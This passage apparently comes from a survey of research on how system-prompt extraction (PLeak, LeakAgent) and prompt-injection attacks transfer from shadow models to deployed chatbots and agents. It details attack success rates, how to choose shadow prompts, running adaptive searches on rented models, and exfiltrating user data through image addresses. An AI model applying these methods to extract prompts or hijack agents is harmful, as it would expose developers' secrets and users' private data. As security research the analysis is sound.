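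When the shadow and secret prompts came from the same collection, very few examples were enough. Queries optimised on two shadow prompts extracted 64.1% of the secret prompts in full, measured by substring match, and eight shadow prompts raised this to 99.2%. A query optimised on two prompts can succeed by making their particular words more likely, which doesn't help extract a third. As the number of shadow prompts grows, favouring particular words helps with a smaller share of them, so a query does better if it makes the model copy whatever text comes before it.

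Eight examples may not be enough in general. Prompts from one collection resemble one another, so eight of them may cover most of the variety in the secrets. An attacker who does not know what the secret looks like would presumably want many more, from many sources. Trend Micro collected and generated about 6,000 system prompts for this reason.

More prompts increase the computation the search needs, because the attacker has to test each candidate query on all of them. A search that tried 512 candidates per step, as GCG does, would need 8,192 evaluations per step with 16 prompts and 307,200 with 600. Trend Micro found that even Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with three billion parameters, used almost 60 gigabytes of graphics memory when it processed 600 prompts at once.

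The attack's success also depends on how the target picks its tokens, which the attacker can't control. Substring match was 97.1% with beam search, which keeps several partial replies as it generates and returns the one with the highest overall probability. The rate fell to 64.6% when the target drew its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

Commercial chat services usually sample tokens at random, so the lower figure is the better estimate of an attacker's success rate on a single attempt. A second independent attempt on each secret could raise that rate to about 87% at most.

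### Changing the model

When Hui and colleagues changed only the model, transfer was weakest from GPT-J to Falcon, where the attack still recovered 63.4% of the secret system prompts in full. By contrast, the jailbreak suffixes that Liao and Sun transferred from Vicuna-7B to Llama-2-7B-Chat all failed, even though the two models share a vocabulary.

GPT-J and Falcon have different vocabularies. The attacker sends the query as text, which the target splits with its own tokenizer, so a string that was 12 tokens on the shadow model may become 15 different tokens on the target. The attack still kept most of its strength, which suggests that the queries did not depend on the exact tokens the search had chosen.

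The attack may have transferred because all language models learn to copy text in much the same way, so that what triggers copying in one tends to trigger it in another. Or the targets may have been easy to attack. GPT-J is a plain text predictor whose developers never trained it to refuse anything, and the other models date from a time when few developers trained a model to keep its instructions secret. Meade and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes also transferred mainly to models with little safety training. The tests of PLeak cannot distinguish between these explanations because they included no target with strong training against leaking.

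### Changing the data

The results varied much more when only the collection of prompts changed. The following table sets both ranges beside the tests that changed model and collection together, by substring match in per cent:

| What differs from the shadow setup | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 63.4 | 100 |
| Collection of prompts only | 23.3 | 99.6 |
| Both | 39.2 | 99.4 |

The 23.3% rate is for queries optimised on prompts from SIQA, a dataset of questions about social situations, and sent to models whose system prompts came from Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film reviews. The Rotten Tomatoes prompts were not inherently hard to extract, since the rate between Rotten Tomatoes and Financial was 99.5%.

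In these tests, it mattered more that the shadow prompts had a similar layout to the secret prompt than that they covered the same topic. The Rotten Tomatoes and Financial prompts share a layout, while the SIQA prompts have a different one. Topic doesn't explain the result, because film reviews are no closer to financial news than to social situations.

The order of PLeak's search may explain this. The search concentrates on the opening tokens, and if all the shadow prompts open in a similar way, a query can get those tokens right either by making the model copy its prompt or by making the usual opening words more likely whatever the prompt contains. Both kinds of query work on a secret prompt with the same layout, because the usual words are correct and the model continues copying from there. On a secret prompt with a different layout, the second kind makes the model begin with the wrong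 words, and the output may never return to the real text. The transfer rates are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

The evidence that layout matters more than topic comes from few collections, and layout is hard to separate from other features. Prompt sets with similar layouts are also likely to have similar lengths and kinds of task. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the same prompts in several layouts and measure how much the rate falls.

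If the pattern holds, an attacker who collects shadow prompts by topic is selecting for the wrong feature. The recipe site's competitor knows that the secret prompt is about cooking, so they gather prompts from other cooking assistants. It would help them more to know whether the developer wrote one paragraph, a numbered list of rules or a series of worked examples, but the site's public pages don't show this. A mixed collection of prompts with many layouts might work better than a set of cooking prompts that all look alike.

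When both the model and the collection changed, the lowest rate was 39.2%, higher than the lowest rate when only the collection changed. This suggests that how much the rate falls depends on the particular pairing, and that a target that readily repeats its input can make up for poorly chosen shadow data.

The same dependence limits the comparison between the two gaps. The collections ranged from film reviews to social questions, but the models were much alike. If the target had had thorough safety training, the model gap could have weakened the attack more than the data gap.

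The secret prompts were also easier to leak than many real ones. They were short, and they were made from datasets for testing language models, such as SIQA and Rotten Tomatoes, so they were probably more uniform than instructions that developers write separately for their own products.

### Later tests on newer models

Other groups have since run PLeak on models that did not exist when Hui and colleagues designed it, and their results contradict one another.

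Nie and colleagues compared it with their own attack. They grouped role instructions from a public collection, awesome-ChatGPT-prompts, by meaning and put each whole group into either the practice set or the test set, so that none of the 58 test prompts, which served as secrets, closely resembled any of the 88 practice prompts. They scored each reply by the number of word changes separating it from the secret, with values near 1 for close agreement, and counted only the best of ten replies.

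On Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, PLeak averaged 0.084. A fully recovered prompt scores about 0.9 or more on this measure, so the attack could have fully recovered at most about one secret prompt in ten. Scores on Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B were also very low. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to the models, since Hui and colleagues had not tested the newest models or any large ones.

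That explanation is incomplete, because size cannot account for the scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are about as large as the models in the original tests. These models also did not resist extraction well. Hand-written requests scored 0.569 on Llama 3.1 8B, nearly seven times PLeak's score, whereas Hui and colleagues had found that PLeak did better than hand-written queries. Failed transfer between models cannot explain the result either, because Nie and colleagues ran PLeak with access to the internals of the model under attack. Either the search did not find a good query even with that access, or the query did not carry over from the practice prompts to the secret ones.

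Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, got almost the opposite result with secrets from the same public collection. Before they added any defence, PLeak recovered these shares of the prompts, in per cent:

| Target | Substring match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 74 | 73 |
| Falcon3 | 78 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 | 97 | 95 |

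Three of the four models are newer than any in the original study, and the oldest, GPT-2 from 2019, leaked least. So being newer does not by itself make a model resistant to PLeak. The exact match and substring match columns are also much closer together than in the original results for Llama 2, where exact match fell far below substring match on one collection.

The two groups differed in how many queries they sent to the target. Nie and colleagues sent only the five that had scored best in practice. Nayan and colleagues sent every candidate the search had produced, and may have counted a secret as leaked if any of them extracted it. If so, their figures apply to an attacker who can send queries freely, and overstate what a single finished query would achieve. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between under 10% and over 90%.

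The popularity of the test prompts may also have raised the rates. The collection has been public for years, and a model trained on these texts could complete one from memory after copying only its first words. But this would apply to both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which the attack did worst, is not immune to PLeak. Trend Micro used one of its optimised strings to make the model reveal an entire system prompt. The company had used a far larger and more varied shadow dataset than the 88 prompts of Nie and colleagues, and had restarted the search many times. Either could explain why it found a working string, but one published example is not enough to estimate a success rate.

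The company's wider test is too small to settle much. The company tried strings optimised on Llama models against ten models from several developers, using five system prompts written by its staff. It made three attempts with each string and checked by eye how much of the prompt had leaked. With only five prompts, one more or one fewer leak changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Trend Micro advises testers to choose a shadow model from the same family as the target, yet its own strings worked better on Mistral's models than on the Llama models for which it had optimised them. An attack may be more likely to succeed on a target that leaks its system prompt easily than on one that closely resembles the shadow model.

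## Prompt leaking against deployed applications

In the tests so far, the researchers chose the target model and supplied its system prompt. An attacker on a real platform can do neither. The developer writes the prompt, the platform may add its own instructions or filters, and users often can't tell which model produces the replies. Hui and colleagues tested PLeak under these conditions on Poe, Quora's platform for publishing chatbots built on other companies' models.

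### Fifty applications on Poe

They drew 50 applications at random from those whose developers had left the system prompt public, so that they could compare the recovered text with the original. They optimised four queries on Llama 2, using role instructions from a collection called ChatGPT-Roles as the shadow dataset, and sent them to each application. As baselines they used two published sets of hand-written queries and two automated jailbreak methods, GCG and AutoDAN. They had adapted both methods to prompt leaking and ran them on the same model and collection. The table gives the share of the 50 prompts that each method recovered, in per cent:

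| Method | Substring match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written queries, weaker set | 16 | 2 |
| Hand-written queries, stronger set | 24 | 20 |
| Adapted GCG | 10 | 8 |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 26 | 18 |
| PLeak, one query | 60 | 42 |
| PLeak, four queries | 72 | 68 |

Sending four queries helps mainly by removing surplus text. The attacker compares the replies in pairs and keeps the longest text that two of them share, which doesn't require knowing the system prompt. The prompt tends to recur across replies, while the model's added remarks vary. The recovered text contained the whole prompt plus something else for 18% of the applications with one query, but only 4% with four. The success rule for the baselines was more generous because it counted a match in any one reply, even though a real attacker would not know which reply matched.

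The 68% rate comes from 34 successes out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 79%. The stronger hand-written set had a 20% rate, with an interval of about 11% to 33%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The interval for a single PLeak query, about 29% to 56%, overlaps slightly with the hand-written set's.

These intervals account only for sampling error. The sample also differed from the applications an attacker would care about, because its prompts were public. Hui and colleagues surveyed 7,165 Poe applications and found that developers had hidden the prompts of 55% of them. They argue that hiding the prompt makes no difference, because PLeak performed equally well on an application of their own whether its prompt was public or private. Their test shows that Poe's privacy setting does not block the attack, but developers who hide their prompts may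 also write them differently. A developer with something to protect is more likely to include an order never to reveal the instructions.

It is unknown how much the shadow model differed from the target models. Poe's applications could run on ChatGPT, PaLM 2 or Llama 2, among others, and for those running on Llama 2, the shadow and target models may have been the same. If 15 of the 50 applications ran on Llama 2 and all 15 leaked, the exact-match rate on the other models would be 19 out of 35, or 54%.

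The shadow prompts probably differed only modestly from the Poe prompts. The shadow prompts gave a chatbot a role to play, as do most of the Poe prompts that Hui and colleagues print as examples, such as those for a weary cashier and a Taoist master. The average lengths were also similar, at 77 tokens for the shadow prompts and 97 for the Poe prompts.

Exact match slightly understates what leaked. In the cashier's prompt, for example, the target corrected the misprint "tried" to "tired" while copying.

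### What the optimisation contributed

Besides including the optimised text, the Poe queries asked the application to alter its output in a way that the attacker could reverse, so that a filter searching for the prompt's exact wording would miss it. Hui and colleagues attribute about 50 percentage points of the substring-match rate to this change. Subtracting 50 points leaves 10% for one query and 22% for four, so by this estimate the optimised text alone did no better than the baselines, which scored between 10% and 26%.

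The subtraction is an inference, since Hui and colleagues report no run of PLeak on Poe without the change. It matters only if the baselines lacked the change, and they apparently did. Hui and colleagues describe it only for PLeak, and a further test on Poe applications also suggests that the baselines lacked it. When they deleted from each reply any sentence that also appeared in the system prompt, all four baselines fell to 0% by exact match, while PLeak still scored 30%. If the baseline queries had also altered the output, some should still have succeeded.

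The comparison on Poe therefore changed two things at once. These are the substring-match rates, in per cent:

| Queries | Ordinary output | Altered output |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 10 to 26 | not reported |
| PLeak, one query | about 10, by subtraction | 60 |
| PLeak, four queries | about 22, by subtraction | 72 |

The results don't include hand-written baseline queries that also ask for altered output, which would settle most of the question. If those queries reached 60%, the optimisation would have added little. If they stayed near 20%, the optimised text must have mattered, perhaps only in combination with the request for altered output. Subtracting one rate from another to separate the two effects assumes that they add up, which may be false.

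Filter evasion is unlikely to explain all 50 points. Hui and colleagues did not know whether Poe filtered its replies. Under their own filter, PLeak's substring-match rate fell from 72% to 34%, or from 36 applications to 17. That filter removed only sentences in the original wording, so if the two runs were otherwise alike, the replies from the other 19 applications must have contained some of the original wording, and Poe let them through. The request may also have helped by making the disclosure look like an editing task. A hand-written query could include the same request.

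PLeak's queries kept more of their success when transferred to Poe than those from adapted GCG and adapted AutoDAN. On the shadow model, Llama 2, with secrets from the role collection, the substring-match rate was 86.7% for adapted GCG, 85.8% for adapted AutoDAN and 99.2% for PLeak. On Poe, the rates for a single query were 10%, 26% and 60%. The altered output may account for some of PLeak's smaller drop.

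PLeak's queries for Poe read as nearly ordinary English requests to restate the instructions. Such a request can work on any model that follows English, even one that has little in common with Llama 2, unlike a nonsense string that happens to exploit one model. The queries may therefore have transferred because of their meaning, in which case the choice of shadow model would matter little.

### Strings optimised on Llama 3

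Trend Micro tried its Llama-optimised strings on GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models, two Mistral models and four Llama models with between 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, and reports that all ten were susceptible. The largest Llama model revealed, word for word, a prompt containing a database version, a table name and an access token. The strings also passed the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure service, where Trend Micro had deployed a small Mistral model.

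The test was small, and the company that ran it sells protection against such attacks. The company doesn't describe sending any ordinary requests for comparison. One of the five system prompts was a single line that gave a secret and an order to protect it, and a plain question might have been enough to extract that line.

A comparison would also show whether the strings did better on Mistral's models because those models leak more easily. Results from Nie and colleagues give that explanation only mixed support, because which model leaked more depended on the kind of request. Their hand-written requests scored 0.448 on Mistral 7B and 0.569 on Llama 3.1 8B. Two automated methods that learned from the target's replies scored higher on Mistral (0.660 against 0.252, and 0.806 against 0.718).

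Nie and colleagues also tested PLeak on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. PLeak succeeded on two, and hand-written requests succeeded on nine. LeakAgent, which Nie and colleagues developed, succeeded on all 12. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write queries, with a higher reward the more closely the target's reply resembles the secret prompt.

PLeak's poor result here is weak evidence against transfer. Its strings were optimised on Llama 3.1 8B and had failed to extract most of the test prompts even there, so there was little success that could transfer. Nie and colleagues had developed or selected the other methods' queries on GPT-4o, where those queries had worked. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model and was probably much closer than Llama to the models behind the store's applications.

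The scoring was also loose. The applications' real prompts were secret, so Nie and colleagues asked researchers outside their team to judge whether the extracted text was related to the application. If the target generated plausible but false instructions, they could pass this test, whereas Hui and colleagues could check each recovered prompt against the original.

### Leaks without a shadow model

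In a 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues tested deployed applications for prompt leaking using queries from public security forums, without optimising them. They tested 200 applications on each of six platforms (Poe, the GPT Store and four run by Chinese technology companies) and sent each query ten times. Overall, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions meant to prevent it.

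Yang and colleagues could not look up the true prompts. When they could reach an application's developers, they asked them to confirm a suspected leak. Otherwise, they counted it as a leak only if the same query produced text with a consistent meaning in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers independently agreed that the text was the system prompt. This test rules out most lucky or invented replies, but it accepts paraphrases and could accept an invention that the model repeats.

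In Hui and colleagues' tests on Poe, the stronger hand-written set recovered only 24% of the prompts by substring match. Yang and colleagues do not match their rates to platforms, but even the lowest was 81%. Several things changed between the two studies. Hui and colleagues reported their leaks to Poe in December 2023, and both the models and the publicly known queries have developed since. The later survey may also have tried more queries on each application, and it did not require a verbatim copy. The 68% looked high beside the 2024 baselines and would be unremarkable beside the 2026 rates, though the scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues used PLeak's published queries only in a separate benchmark of defences, so nobody has compared those queries with the forum queries on the same deployed applications.

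Hand-written queries also do well against closed models in a laboratory test, where the true prompts are known. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, wrote three queries and tested them on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 with three collections of system prompts. They counted a reply as a success if its semantic similarity to the prompt was at least 0.9, a looser criterion than substring match. Success rates ranged from 45.5% to 99.2% on GPT-4 and from 28.7% to 80% on GPT-4.1. On the role collection that Hui and colleagues used as shadow data, the rates were 97% to 99% for GPT-4 and 29% to 41% for GPT-4.1, so changing only the model version can shift the leak rate by more than 50 percentage points.

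Das and colleagues also claim to outperform PLeak, with exact-match rates of 87.4% against PLeak's 72.8% on Llama and 71.5% against 59.5% on Falcon. But they measured their own rates on Llama 3 and Falcon 3 and took PLeak's from its original paper, which used Llama 2 and the first Falcon, so the comparison cannot show which queries are better.

More recent commercial models leak too, at least to a persistent attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three credentials in a system prompt and added no defence beyond the model's own training. An attacking language model wrote ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. Software scored the replies, and the attacker reworked the most successful messages for the next round. Each message was sent in a separate conversation.

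A reply earned 0.30 for each credential it revealed and 0.10 for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the full score of 1.00 within ten rounds, or about 100 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 0.90 by round 300, after about 3,000 messages, when it gave all three credentials in one reply.

The results don't reliably show which model resists best, because each model attacked itself. Claude's slower progress may mean that it defended the credentials better, or that it was a weaker or more reluctant attacker. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and they recommend such testing in the paper. Still, the score depends on whether the reply contains the exact credentials, which leaves little room for generous judging.

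The attacker and the target were the same model, but the attack was adaptive and did not use a shadow model, so the queries did not have to transfer. In their other campaigns, Deep and colleagues found that asking for help with a task that needed the prompt could succeed where direct demands had failed. This fits the suspicion that PLeak's altered output worked on Poe partly because it turned the leak into an editing task.

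### A control group for transfer

An optimised query can make an application reveal its prompt even if the optimisation contributed nothing. If ordinary requests leak the prompts of nine applications in ten, almost any clear request will appear to transfer, including one never run on a shadow model. Zou and colleagues faced the same problem with jailbreaks, and could measure how much the suffix added because they also had success rates for the request alone. A study of prompt leaking similarly needs to measure how often unoptimised requests succeed.

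To isolate the effect of the optimised text, researchers would have to compare it with unoptimised queries sent to the same applications, keeping the number of queries and attempts, the output format requested, the method of combining replies and the scoring rule the same. Hui and colleagues, Trend Micro, and Nie and colleagues did not run such a control on the applications or models they attacked.

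Using hand-written queries as a control shows whether optimisation improves on the simplest alternative. Paraphrasing the optimised query shows whether its particular tokens matter. If the paraphrase works equally well, the attacker has found a persuasive request and could have done so without gradients. To test whether it helps for the shadow model to resemble the target, researchers would have to optimise queries on several shadow models that differ in how similar they are to the target, then send all the queries to the same applications.

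High leak rates make any of these comparisons difficult. Suppose optimised queries leak the prompts of 90 applications out of 100 and hand-written queries leak 85, with 84 leaked by both. The results then differ for only seven applications, six leaked only by the optimised queries and one only by the hand-written ones. If the two kinds of query were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance in one test out of eight.

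Researchers could test transfer more clearly on applications that resist ordinary requests, but they would have to select them carefully. If a hand-written query has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, about half of the applications that resisted it once will leak the next time. A researcher who sent only optimised queries on the second attempt would count those leaks as transfer, so researchers need to resend the hand-written queries as controls alongside the optimised ones.

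Another experiment by Nie and colleagues, on models with known system prompts, comes closest to such a control. They developed queries on Llama 3.1 8B with three automated methods and sent them to GPT-4o. The similarity scores fell by 37.7% on average. LeakAgent's fell least, by 26.4%, which would take its score from 0.718 on Llama to about 0.53 on GPT-4o. Hand-written requests scored 0.471 on GPT-4o, so LeakAgent kept only a small advantage. However, Nie and colleagues had chosen the hand-written requests by testing them on GPT-4o, and a fresh set might have scored lower.

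## Prompt injections carried from small open models to commercial agents

An application can leak its system prompt just by writing text, but an attacker who plants an instruction in an email wants the agent to act, for example by sending a message or paying a bill. One wrong detail in the command can make the attempt fail. Hofer and colleagues optimised such injections on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tested them on seven other models. The injections kept much of their effectiveness on larger Qwen models but almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks have transferred much better to products and fine-tuned models derived from a published model.

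### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging app Slack. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the calendar entry the agent reads contains an order to email a stranger. Once the agent has finished, software inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the email went out. If the agent promised to send it but didn't, the attack would count as a failure.

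AgentDojo has more than 900 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of the four settings, which made 80 pairs.

Little in the model's input distinguishes the planted instruction from the user's request, because the software joins the system prompt, the user's message and the calendar entry into one sequence of tokens. Only markers show where each part begins.

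### Optimising on Qwen3-4B

The injections were generated with GCG, the search method that Zou and colleagues had used for jailbreaks. Each one contains the attacker's goal in plain words, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. In a preliminary test on the office tasks, this layout succeeded in about 14% of trials, compared with 8% when all 30 tokens came first and 3% when they all came last.

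Hofer and colleagues searched for injections that made the agent more likely to say it would do what the attacker wants, much as Zou and colleagues had aimed for an agreeable opening line. They did not target the exact command that sends the email because such commands are long and a small error makes them invalid. In a smaller comparison, this choice raised the success rate from about 5% to 13%. However, the test measures whether the agent carries out the action, which the search does not directly optimise.

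They made single-task injections by running a separate search for each pair. For universal injections, they searched for one set of surrounding tokens that worked across 18 training pairs from the office, banking and Slack settings. They left out the travel setting to test the tokens on a setting not used in training.

Across all 80 pairs, the single-task injections succeeded in 23.0% of trials on Qwen3-4B and the universal ones in 24.1%. Without optimised tokens, the attacker's goal worked about 25% of the time on Slack, 20% in the bank and almost never in the other two settings, an average of about 11%. Optimisation roughly doubled that rate, but the injections still failed in about three trials in four on the model they were optimised on.

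### Transfer within and beyond the Qwen family

For the transfer test, Hofer and colleagues picked 20 pairs on which the injections had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. They had four injections for each pair, from searches with different random seeds, and tried each one six times, which makes 480 trials per target. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Single-task | Universal |
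|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The single-task injections were stronger than the universal ones on the source model but weaker on every larger Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B they kept 40% of their original success rate, while the universal ones kept 76%. Optimising an injection across 18 different cases keeps it from depending much on the quirks of any one case, and may also make it depend less on the quirks of the source model. If so, a more varied shadow dataset helps to close the model gap as well as the data gap.

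Some of the fall from 61.3% may not be due to the change of model. Choosing pairs because they succeeded on Qwen3-4B favours pairs that succeeded there by chance, so the source rate is too high if it comes from the same trials as the selection. The transfer results also omit a control, the success rate of the bare goal on the larger Qwen models. This control is needed because every injection contains the attacker's goal in plain English, which sometimes works by itself.

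Hofer and colleagues conclude that the barrier to transfer is the model family and not just size. Size seems to matter little within the Qwen family: Qwen3-235B is about seven times as large as Qwen3-32B, and the single-task rate barely changed. But the three Qwen targets were all open models and the four targets from other families were all commercial, so the test can't separate the effect of family from other differences between open and commercial models. The commercial models may have resisted because their developers trained them harder against injections, in which case a different family with weaker training might have been easy to attack.

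GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, even when the injection told it not to. The attack then fails because nobody supplies the details, whether or not the optimised tokens had any effect.

The 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is about 37 successes in 480 trials, but the universal attack had only four sets of surrounding tokens, one for each seed. A single strong set could account for all the successes. If so, an attacker who identified it would succeed much more often than 7.7% of the time.

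Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one source model and optimising over several at once might improve transfer. Zou and colleagues saw a large gain on Claude 1 when they added Guanaco to Vicuna. A source model with four billion parameters is also very different from a commercial model, and the gap might be smaller for an attacker who starts from one of the largest open models. All seven targets date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

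Other results that Hofer and colleagues cite are mixed. In a large public competition, 95 attacks succeeded on a Qwen model but failed on every closed model, although that count alone doesn't give a transfer rate. AutoInject, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections, reportedly produced transferable ones with high success rates on several commercial models.

### Searching on the target itself

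Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a search that needs only the target's responses. One language model writes candidate injections, the target agent reads them, and another language model scores each response from 1 to 10. TAP keeps the best eight candidates, and the first model writes three new versions of each. With these settings, a TAP run tries roughly 100 candidates, while a GCG run computes the loss for about 205,000.

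TAP succeeded in about 45% of trials on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice GCG's rate. TAP also produced the GPT-5 results mentioned earlier, in which universal injections had a 4.7% success rate but succeeded at least once on 24 of the 80 pairs (30%). GCG injections from the open models succeeded in under 1% of trials on GPT-5. TAP was tested on the full set of pairs, while the transfer test used only pairs on which the attack had already worked somewhere.

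The attacks being compared differ in more than the attacker's access to the target, because TAP's injections are readable English written by GPT-5. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the universal injections instead, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. So querying GPT-5 was not enough without a capable model to write the injections.

A cleaner test would send the injections that TAP found on Qwen3-4B unchanged to GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues report no such test, but their examples suggest that many of these injections would fail. On Qwen3-4B, a message posing as an urgent system override often worked at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored such messages. The injections that worked on GPT-5 presented the attacker's action as a normal part of the document or as a step that the user's task required. A search on Qwen3-4B is unlikely to find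 these, because it stops once a cruder message succeeds. Injections optimised on a weak shadow model can therefore fail on the target even when they contain no strange tokens.

When TAP searched directly on GPT-5, its injections no longer had to transfer between models, but they still had to transfer to new settings. Its universal injections still worked on new combinations of tasks in the three training settings, but their success rate fell to 0% on travel. All 24 broken pairs must therefore come from the 60 pairs outside travel, a rate of 40%. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's success rate fell only slightly on travel. Perhaps injections work on GPT-5 only when they fit their surroundings closely, and a fake invoice that fits a banking task looks out of place in a hotel booking.

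TAP requires access to the agent's full responses and the commands it issues, which someone who emails a stranger's assistant can't see. But an attacker who knows which commercial model the assistant runs on can rent the same model, give it invented emails and run TAP on that setup. The attacker then has a shadow model identical to the target's, even though the weights stay secret. For products built on a rented model, this is probably better than optimising on a small open one.

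A better judge model could also raise TAP's success rates on GPT-5. Only 29.4% of the GPT-5 responses that the judge marked as successes were real successes, so much of the search went into injections that didn't work.

### What the gradients were worth

Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that picked replacement tokens at random instead of using gradients, with everything else unchanged. On the Slack and office tasks, 40 pairs in all, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials on Qwen3-4B and the ordinary version in about 25%. At least one attempt succeeded on 67% of the pairs with the random version and 50% with the ordinary one. These results give no sign that the gradients helped, though there are too few pairs to show that random choices are better.

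The random version still needs the shadow model, because it computes the loss for every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest. A closed service that returns only text doesn't provide the loss. The shadow model seems to have been useful in this experiment because it gave an exact score for as many candidates as the attacker could test. If a commercial service revealed the probability of any chosen output, an attacker could run the same search on the target and would not need a shadow model.

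Two studies that Hofer and colleagues cite are consistent with this result. RAILS, a gradient-free search method, matched gradient-based methods at jailbreaking. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were the least effective of several they tried on AgentDojo.

However, the weakness may be specific to GCG rather than shared by all gradient-based attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote and tested new attack algorithms, starting from 33 published methods and their results. They practised on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B in turn, trying to find a short input that makes the model output ten random tokens.

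Claude's best algorithm combines parts of earlier ones and depends heavily on gradients. It represents each position in the input as an adjustable mixture of tokens, follows the gradient, and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. On new random targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached an average loss of 0.26. A strong published variant of GCG reached 4.02 with its standard settings and 2.45 after an automated search for better settings. An attacker who used GCG with ordinary settings could easily underestimate what they can do with a shadow model's weights.

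*Claudini* also reports that the new algorithms "transfer directly" to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training to resist prompt injection. They succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of an earlier method. But only the algorithms moved between models. They optimised each injection on Meta-SecAlign itself, with full access to its weights, so the experiment did not test whether inputs transfer from a shadow model to a closed target.

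The result is relevant to the low initial success rate on Qwen3-4B in the AgentDojo study. A better search might produce injections that work far more often on Qwen3-4B, and more of them might then work on other models. But they might also fit Qwen3-4B so closely that fewer transfer. The 100% rate doesn't show which would happen. It also comes from an easier task, in which the attacker only had to make the model write "Hacked", not issue a correct command.

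### Products that run a published model

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked two commercial chat agents with much more success. Their prompts make an agent collect words from the user's conversation and put them in the web address of an image. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the words to the attacker's server. The optimised prompts look like gibberish, so a user who copies one from a prompt-sharing site can't see what it does.

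Fu and colleagues optimised one prompt on Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and sent it to LeChat, Mistral's own chat product, set to its Nemo model. They optimised the other on GLM-4-9B and sent it to ChatGLM, from the same developer. They didn't know the exact weights behind either product but thought it reasonable to assume these were close to the published ones. The gap between the shadow and target models was therefore small and may have been zero.

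The data gap was small too. The practice conversations were 100 exchanges between people and ChatGPT, and the test conversations came from the same collection. The table shows how often the agent produced a correctly formed image command, in per cent:

| Open model and product | Hand-written prompt, open model | Optimised prompt, open model | Optimised prompt, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo and LeChat | 86 | 90.0 | 84.7 |
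| GLM-4-9B and ChatGLM | 0 | 89.6 | 99.0 |

Fu and colleagues could not test the hand-written prompts on the products because of a daily limit on messages, so the product results, where a control matters most, have none. This gap could be serious for LeChat, because a plain request produced the command 86% of the time on Mistral-Nemo and might have worked as well on LeChat as the optimised prompt did. ChatGLM gives better evidence of transfer. On GLM-4-9B, neither the hand-written prompt nor the text from which the search started ever produced the command, so the optimisation created the effect that carried over to ChatGLM.

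For Mistral, the optimisation improved the content of the leaks more than their frequency. On the open model, GPT-4o judged that the leaked words captured something important about the conversation in 83.7% of cases with the optimised prompt and 38.3% with the hand-written one. On LeChat, the optimised prompt's rate fell to 66.3%. Fu and colleagues think the rate fell because the products' replies contained code blocks and search results, which were absent from the practice conversations. If they are right, the drop came from this difference in the data rather than from the change of model.

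Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, noted that Mistral had since locked down images in LeChat. This fix closes the route by which the personal details left the conversation. It doesn't require the model to resist the prompt, so it should work equally well against prompts that nobody has found yet.

### Fine-tuned descendants of a public model

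Many companies fine-tune a published model on their own data and keep the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attack on the public model works on these fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five ordinary datasets, covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics, to make 40 targets. They tested jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests, not agent actions, so any harmful reply counted as a success. An automated judge scored the replies.

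The table gives GCG's average success rates, in per cent, by the model on which the attacker ran the search. The last column is for a search on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together.

| Public model | On the descendant itself | On its public model | On Llama 2 and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
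| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
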